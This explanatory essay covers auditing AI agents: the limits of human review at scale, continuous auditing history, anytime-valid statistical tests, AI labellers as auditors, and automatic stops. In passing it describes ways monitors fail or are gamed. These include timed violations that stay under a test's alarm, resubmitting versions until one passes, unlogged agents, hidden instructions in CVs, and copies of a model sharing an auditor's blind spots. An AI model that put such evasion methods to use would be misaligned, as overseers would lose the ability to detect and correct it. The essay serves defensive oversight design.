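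*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work for agents, especially when their actions are irreversible. If the recruitment company's agent reveals an applicant's job search to their current employer, the company can switch off the agent but can't make the employer forget. Even when the company could still prevent further harm, Vadlamani and colleagues think it would have too little time to retrain the model fully and would need a quicker fix.

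### What periodic human review still does well

The most important objection is that nobody needs to check all 8.64 million actions. Most might be harmless, such as opening a file. If only one in 1,000 could affect somebody outside the company, 8,640 actions a day would need review, and 18 people could do it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends this approach, with limits on what agents can do without further authorisation, so that people can concentrate on the most important decisions.

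This greatly weakens the argument from volume, but the company must still identify the right 8,640 actions. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not and agreed only moderately with each other. The paper also found that sending every action to a person who gets tired was less safe than sending only some.

A second objection is that many of the things auditors examine change slowly, such as the powers of a company's board and whether staff are afraid to report problems. Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic, in-depth reviews of governance and safety culture, with extra reviews after events such as a serious incident. Human speed is an advantage in these reviews, because an auditor learns about a company's culture by talking to people and giving them time to answer.

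Sampling also works better than the example of 54,000 faulty actions may suggest. If 5% of the agents' actions were faulty, a sample of 480 would almost certainly reveal the problem and let an auditor estimate the rate to within about two percentage points. To check whether agents pass men more often than women, an auditor needs enough applicants of each sex, but that number doesn't grow with the number of agents.

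Much of the testing is already automatic. Rao and colleagues note that by 2008 software developers were building automated checks into every stage of their work. In the earlier example of 240 model releases, a program could compare every approval with its release in seconds, so the auditor wouldn't need to rely on a sample of 25. But the comparison wouldn't show whether the reviewer had thought about the model.

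Delays for human review can also be deliberate. A company that requires two people to sign a large payment accepts the delay for a chance to stop a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add such delays at important points in an agent's work. Even *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents should take over routine review, would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and code for which a named person must be legally accountable. But frequent delays remove much of the benefit of using an agent, so delays are most worthwhile for actions that are both rare and hard to undo.

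Finally, experiments may make people look worse at oversight than they are. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) examined studies of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. The four studies that found no such bias all gave experts tasks that fitted their work, while most of the studies that did find it used online workers with no stake in the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A professional auditor might therefore do much better than Beck and colleagues' participants. Expertise helps people recognise faults, but it doesn't give them more time. In He and colleagues' study of professionals doing their own jobs, reviews still became less thorough when the work doubled.

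### Which parts depend on human speed

The argument therefore holds for only some parts of auditing. A yearly audit can show whether the recruitment company's agents tend to favour men, but it's very unlikely to find a single email that an agent sent to the wrong person last night.

| Part of auditing | Does it depend on human speed? | Is that a problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing criteria and deciding which harms are serious | Yes | Rarely, because these decisions can last for months |
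| Assessing governance and culture | Yes | Rarely, if serious incidents trigger an early review |
| Measuring common faults | Partly: people may have to judge the sample | Not because of volume, but the result goes out of date when the system changes |
| Checking signatures, permissions and approval dates | No | No, because software can check every record |
| Finding rare faults, or faults spread across many agents | Yes, if people do the reading | Yes, because they would have to read a large share of the records |
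| Approving an agent's actions | Yes | Yes, unless the actions are few enough for people to consider properly |
| Stopping harm that is under way | Yes, if a person has to notice it first | Yes, especially when the harm is irreversible |

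## Can audits run continuously?

Software can repeat many audit tests every day or every few seconds, and some statistical tests can follow a stream of results indefinitely without raising too many false alarms. But these tests rely on a judgment about which actions broke the rules. AI systems can make that judgment fast enough to keep up with AI agents, but they make mistakes that are easy to miss, so people still have to check their work.

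### What accountants and cloud companies automated

*Continuous auditing* means collecting and testing evidence automatically while a system runs. Foalem and colleagues distinguish it from continuous monitoring, which a company's managers use to check their own controls. Auditors use continuous auditing, though the software may be much the same.

The idea of continuous auditing dates from the mid-1980s, when researchers at Bell Labs, part of the American telephone company AT&T, began developing a system called CPAS to audit very large computer systems. *CPAS/CCM experiences* (Vasarhelyi, 1996), written by the project's leader, describes how it worked. CPAS took copies of reports that a system already produced and extracted key figures from them. For a billing system, these might be the number of bills due, the number held back because of errors, and the total amount billed. CPAS then checked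 whether the figures were consistent with each other and raised an alarm if the discrepancy was too large.

The alarms had four levels. The lowest reported faults in the audit software, the next alerted the managers running the system, the third called in an auditor, and the highest warned auditors and top management of a crisis. Auditors could therefore repeat yearly tests every day and look only at the exceptions.

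CPAS still required a lot of human work. The developers interviewed auditors and studied their old working papers to learn which rules they followed, and someone had to decide how large a discrepancy should trigger an alarm. Vasarhelyi thought most organisations probably lacked the data and experience to set these thresholds, and expected CPAS to cost more to start up than a traditional audit.

Bell Labs tested CPAS for four years but never adopted it, according to a 2002 article in the finance magazine CFO. Vasarhelyi told the magazine that this was partly because other departments objected that CPAS was monitoring, not auditing. Continuous auditing spread anyway, and *Putting Continuous Auditing Theory into Practice* (2018) cites a 2006 survey in which half of the responding firms used some continuous auditing techniques, though that could mean anything from one automated test to a full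 system.

*Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls* (Alles, Brennan and colleagues, 2018) describes a pilot at Siemens' American internal IT audit department. The audit software had read-only access to data in the company's business system. The team had to separate the audit procedures it could turn into exact rules from those it couldn't. It concluded that people greatly underestimate how much of an auditor's judgement can become a rule.

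The pilot's main difficulty was preventing "alarm floods", which might lead Siemens' auditors to ignore the alarms or switch them off (Best, Singh and Halliday, 2023, *Reducing Barriers to Adoption of CCM Through Alarm Management*). The pilot team arranged the alarms in a hierarchy and sent each to the people whose role it concerned. Best and colleagues interviewed six assurance professionals in Australia, who saw alarm floods as a key barrier to adopting CCM. One suggested remedy was to raise an alarm only after more than three months of exceptions. That might suit a control over expense claims, but AI agents could do a great deal of harm in that time.

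Cloud security has also moved towards continuous audits. *Continuous Auditing and Continuous Certification* (Pannetrat, 2020) describes a plan by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, to give customers assurance every month, day or even hour. The US government has a similar aim for FedRAMP, its programme for approving the cloud services that federal agencies use. FedRAMP's older process relies on yearly assessments and a security plan that often runs to 800 pages or more. In March 2025, FedRAMP launched an alternative called 20x, which replaces much of this with automated checks of "key security indicators", or measurable security outcomes.

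In the second pilot phase of 20x, companies had to automate the checks for at least 70% of the indicators, according to AWS. FedRAMP's *persistent validation and assessment* rules from early 2026 required checks of machine-based resources at least every seven days, or every three days for more sensitive services, and checks of everything else at least every three months. Under FedRAMP's rules for assessors, outside assessors had to examine whether the automated checks were effective and complete, so their work shifted from checking the service towards evaluating those automated checks.

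These methods work well when software can calculate the right answer, such as whether the amounts on two lists match or whether a server has the latest security update. Software can't calculate whether a recruitment agent gave an applicant the true reason for a rejection. The logging study in an earlier section also found that AI systems may not record the figures an auditor needs.

### Findings that expire

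For the leading AI companies, Brundage and colleagues propose matching the frequency of each check to how quickly its subject changes:

| Subject | When auditors check it | Example at the recruitment company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, safety culture, security, response to incidents | Every year or six months, in depth | Interviews about whether staff feel able to report problems |
| Training runs, releases, incidents | After each event | Who approved the agents' new version, and on what evidence |
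| A system's behaviour, settings and patterns of use | Continuously, by software | How many emails go to people who aren't on a shortlist |

Each finding would list the conditions it depends on, and auditors would flag or downgrade the finding if any condition stopped holding. For example, an auditor might find that the recruitment company's agents email only shortlisted applicants. That finding might depend on the agents running version 4.2 and on the email tool blocking all other addresses. Software could check the version by remote attestation and compare the tool's settings with an approved copy every minute. If the vendor installed version 4.3, the finding would be marked "under review" until the auditor had examined the new version. Brundage and colleagues also imagine a public website that shows each company's current audit conclusions.

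This would be much better than a yearly report that doesn't show readers whether it still applies. But the auditor has to choose the conditions for suspending a finding well. If every update suspended it, a company whose vendor released updates every two weeks would never have a valid finding if each review took three weeks. If only important updates counted, someone would have to decide which ones were important.

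A list of conditions also covers only changes the auditor anticipated. For example, the finding about emails would still count as valid even if applicants started hiding instructions to the agents in their CVs. Only monitoring what the agents do could reveal that.

### Why daily tests raise false alarms

Suppose the recruitment company claims that at most 1% of its agents' actions break a certain rule. An auditor could take a new sample every day and apply an ordinary significance test at the 5% level. If the true rate is exactly 1%, each test has about a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 51% after two weeks (1 − 0.95¹⁴) and about 79% after 30 days, and a false alarm is almost certain within a year.

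Adding each day's sample to the previous ones and testing the total helps only a little. Because the tests overlap, the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly, to between 15% and 20% after ten days, but it keeps growing for as long as the auditor continues. The 5% figure applies to an auditor who fixes the sample size in advance and tests once, but a continuous auditor checks the results all the time and wants to stop as soon as they look bad.

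Statisticians have developed *anytime-valid* tests for this situation, which remain valid no matter when the auditor checks the results or stops. One version works like a series of bets against the company's claim. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1. Each action that breaks the rule multiplies the money by 4.96, and each action that doesn't multiplies it by 0.96. The test raises an alarm if the total reaches $20.

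The multipliers reflect how much better a violation rate of 5% would explain each result than a rate of 1%. A violation is five times as likely at the higher rate, and a good action is 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, times as likely. Changing 5 to 4.96 makes up for the rounding, so that the bet is exactly fair when the true rate is 1%:

0.01 × 4.96 + 0.99 × 0.96 = 1

If the company's claim is true, the auditor's money therefore can't grow on average, which limits the chance of a false alarm. Suppose many auditors start with $1 each, test companies whose claims are true, and stop and raise an alarm if they reach $20. If more than one in 20 reached $20, the auditors would have more than $1 each on average, which is impossible because no bet was in their favour. So the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, even if the test runs for years.

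If the true rate is 5%, the money tends to grow. The average gain per action, measured in natural logarithms, is 0.05 × ln 4.96 + 0.95 × ln 0.96, or about 0.041. The money has to grow by ln 20, which is about 3.0, so at this average rate the alarm comes after about 73 actions. The actual wait depends on when the violations happen:

| Number of violations | The alarm sounds if the last of them comes by |
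|---|---|
| 2 | Action 7 |
| 3 | Action 47 |
| 4 | Action 87 |
| 5 | Action 127 |
| 10 | Action 328 |

A person could check 73 randomly chosen actions in little more than an hour at one a minute, so the auditor wouldn't need AI to detect a fault this common. Rare faults take much longer. If the company claimed a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 and the true rate was 5 in 10,000, a similar test would need about 7,400 actions, which would take one reviewer about 15 working days.

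The test also responds slowly if a system behaves well at first and then gets worse. After 1,000 actions without a violation, the auditor would have almost no money left. If the violation rate then rose to 5%, the alarm would come about 1,060 actions later. The auditor could start again with $1 every morning, but each new test would bring another 5% chance of a false alarm. Raising the alarm level from $20 to $7,300 would keep the total chance of a false alarm over a year to 5%. At a true violation rate of 5%, the alarm would still come quickly, after about 215 actions.

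### Who decides what counts as a violation?

This kind of test fits a proposal by Vadlamani and colleagues to treat auditing as a statistical problem of monitoring violations under uncertainty. The auditor would turn requirements such as fairness or safety into measurable constraints, keep estimating the risk that the system breaks them, and trigger an intervention when the risk became too high. The paper cites anytime-valid tests as one basis for this. It also discusses *conformal prediction*, which gives a set of possible answers and, under certain assumptions, controls how often the set misses the right one.

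Vadlamani and colleagues propose a research agenda but don't test it. They acknowledge that the constraints are often missing, because much work on AI safety assumes that people will know unsafe behaviour when they see it. The betting test can't work with that assumption, because it needs a yes or no for every sampled action and treats each answer as correct.

Suppose an AI system labels the actions, and it flags every violation but also wrongly flags 2% of good actions. If the agents break the rule exactly 1% of the time, the company is keeping its promise, but the labeller flags 2.98% of actions. The auditor's money then tends to grow, so a false alarm is certain eventually. At the average rate of growth, it comes after about 370 actions.

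If the agents never break the rule, the labeller flags 2% of actions. With these multipliers, the money tends to grow only when the labeller flags more than about 2.5% of actions, so a false alarm is no longer certain. The chance of one is still between 30% and 46%, far above the promised 5%. A more sensitive test, with multipliers of 1.99 and 0.99, would be certain to raise a false alarm, after about 770 actions.

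A labeller can also miss violations. If the agents broke the rule 5% of the time and the labeller detected only 40% of violations, it would flag 2% of actions. The original test would then probably never raise the alarm, even though the agents were breaking the rule five times as often as the company claimed.

An auditor who knows the labeller's error rate can allow for it. If the labeller wrongly flags 2% of good actions, the auditor would test whether it flags more than 2.98% of all actions. With suitable multipliers, this test would detect a true violation rate of 5% after about 150 actions, roughly twice as many as with a perfect labeller. The error rate may change whenever the agents take on a new kind of task, which is harder to allow for.

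### AI systems as auditors

The recruitment company's agents take 8.64 million actions a day. Only software could label them all, and for most rules that software would have to be an AI system. The evidence on how well AI systems audit is limited and mixed.

The investigators from METR and Redwood Research could not have examined the attack on Hugging Face without AI analysts, but the analysts made mistakes that took time to notice. The agent in the *AuditBench* experiments found the hidden behaviour in 58% of runs with its best tool. This overstates its ability as an auditor, because only one of its ten guesses had to be right, and in a real audit someone would have to check all ten.

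In Yoo's experiment, mentioned earlier, a small AI auditor readily cited internal data from the wrong case. Yoo also tested other kinds of evidence. The auditor, Qwen 2.5 7B, received ten different evidence packages for each of 60 policy passages and produced 600 reports.

Human reviewers wrote their own answers for each passage before they saw any reports. They then scored the reports on all 60 passages for four of the packages. One package contained notes and quotations from the passage. Another contained internal data from a second model, Gemma 2 2B, that Yoo had collected while it processed the passage. The third combined the notes with the internal data. The last contained internal data from a different case, and the AI auditor was not told about the switch. These are the average scores out of 5:

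| Evidence supplied | Correctness | Claims tied to the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal data | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Notes and internal data | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal data from the wrong case | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Many reports were still mostly correct when the auditor had evidence from the wrong case, because it could read the passage for itself. One report covered a passage about confidentiality and complaints from Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms. The report was partly correct but cited evidence about transparency that belonged to another case. A reader who checked only whether the conclusions sounded right could easily have accepted it.

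The auditor seems to have cited whatever was easiest to read. Some of the internal data consisted of short labels, such as "transparency", that describe patterns in a model's activations. The auditor cited 93% of these labels when they came from the right case and 96% when they came from the wrong one. The number of citations in a report is therefore a poor guide to its quality.

Internal data alone did not help, even when they came from the right case. In 53 of 60 cases, the claims in reports based on internal data were less closely tied to the passage than those in reports based on notes. Reports based on both were the most useful, but the combined package contained about seven times as many items as the notes alone, so the amount of evidence may explain the improvement.

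Today's best models are far more capable than Qwen 2.5 7B and might detect that the evidence was irrelevant. The method is the experiment's most valuable contribution because any audit firm can give its own AI auditor evidence from the wrong case and check whether it flags the mismatch.

### Checking the automated auditor

Vadlamani and colleagues ask who audits the auditor when an AI model does the auditing. People can check an AI labeller without repeating all its work. They can plant known violations among the agents' actions and count how many the labeller catches. They can also check a random sample of good actions for false flags. If the labeller flagged none of 600 good actions, they could be 95% confident that it wrongly flags fewer than 0.5% of good actions. One reviewer could check 600 actions in a little over a day, but someone would have to repeat the checks whenever the labeller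 or the agents' work changed.

A second AI labeller is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two labellers each miss 20% of violations and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 4% of violations. If they are copies of one model and tend to miss the same violations, that figure can rise to 20%, at which point the second copy catches nothing the first missed.

The same problem arises when the auditor and the auditee use the same model. If an agent treats asking an applicant's current employer for a reference as acceptable, a copy auditing it may do the same. The METR and Redwood team faced this risk because its AI analysts ran on one of the two models under investigation. A model from another company may have different blind spots, but it may also have learned from similar data. The auditor can check for shared blind spots by comparing which planted violations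 each model misses.

Companies can also adapt to a check once they know how it works. In the betting test with multipliers of 4.96 and 0.96, 40 good actions in a row more than cancel one violation. Agents that broke the rule exactly once in every 41 actions, a rate of 2.4%, would never trigger the alarm. The auditor can detect this pattern by putting half of the starting dollar on smaller bets with multipliers of 1.99 and 0.99, which trigger the alarm after about 530 actions.

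Auditors have a much harder time with a company that learns which violations the labeller misses, or that keeps submitting new versions of a system until one passes. Vadlamani and colleagues would count an audit as successful if its results helped the developer produce a version that passed. But if each faulty version had a 10% chance of passing, a developer that submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of getting at least one through. Auditors should therefore use new tests for each version and record the failures.

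Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to look at auditors' private test questions or train on them without consent. Auditors could also hide distinctive text in the questions to help detect later whether a model had trained on them. The paper also recommends keeping open-ended attacks by human experts, since standard procedures can miss new kinds of faults.

None of this helps if the evidence never reaches the auditor. In the *CFO* article, a consultant pointed out that a dishonest chief executive could have a transaction removed from the accounting system, so the audit software would never detect it. An AI company could likewise run some of its agents without logging their actions.

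### What it would cost

Labelling every action may be affordable. Suppose the labeller must read 1,000 tokens to judge each action, at a price of $1 per million tokens. Labelling all 8.64 million actions would cost $8,640 a day, or about $3.2 million a year. Labelling a random sample of 10,000 actions a day would cost $10 and would be enough to measure common faults, but would miss most rare ones.

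Checking false flags could cost far more than the computing. If the labeller wrongly flagged 2% of the actions, people would have to check about 173,000 false flags a day. At one a minute, that would take 360 reviewers working eight hours each, who would cost $144,000 a day at $50 an hour. An audit firm would therefore gain more from a labeller with fewer false flags than from a cheaper one. It could also have a slower, more accurate model check the flagged actions before any person saw them, as long as that model didn't dismiss real violations.

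### Who can stop the system?

Early proponents of continuous auditing suggested that audit software could shut down a company's transaction system when it detected a serious violation. Critics quoted by *CFO* thought this would destroy the distinction between auditing a company and running it. They had a good argument, because auditors who decide when to stop a system are helping to manage it and may later have to judge their own decisions. Siemens' software avoided this problem because it could only read data.

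The argument for stopping agents automatically is that people may respond too slowly. The recruitment company's agents take 100 actions a second. If 5% of these break the rule and a manager takes 30 minutes to respond to the alarm, the agents take another 180,000 actions, of which 9,000 break the rule.

The company could reconcile the two arguments by agreeing in advance on what an alarm will do. For example, it could program its own systems to suspend the agents' permission to send emails when the auditor's alarm sounds, and let managers restore it after a review. The auditor would control the alarm but not the agents. A false alarm would also be less disruptive if it suspended one permission instead of shutting everything down, so the company might accept a more sensitive test.

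Findings that expire would give auditors another kind of influence, because auditors could withdraw their assurance without intervening in the system. This would matter most if a law or a customer's contract required the company to stop using the agents once the finding lapsed. Otherwise the company could read the alarm and carry on, as OpenAI's on-call staff did two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.
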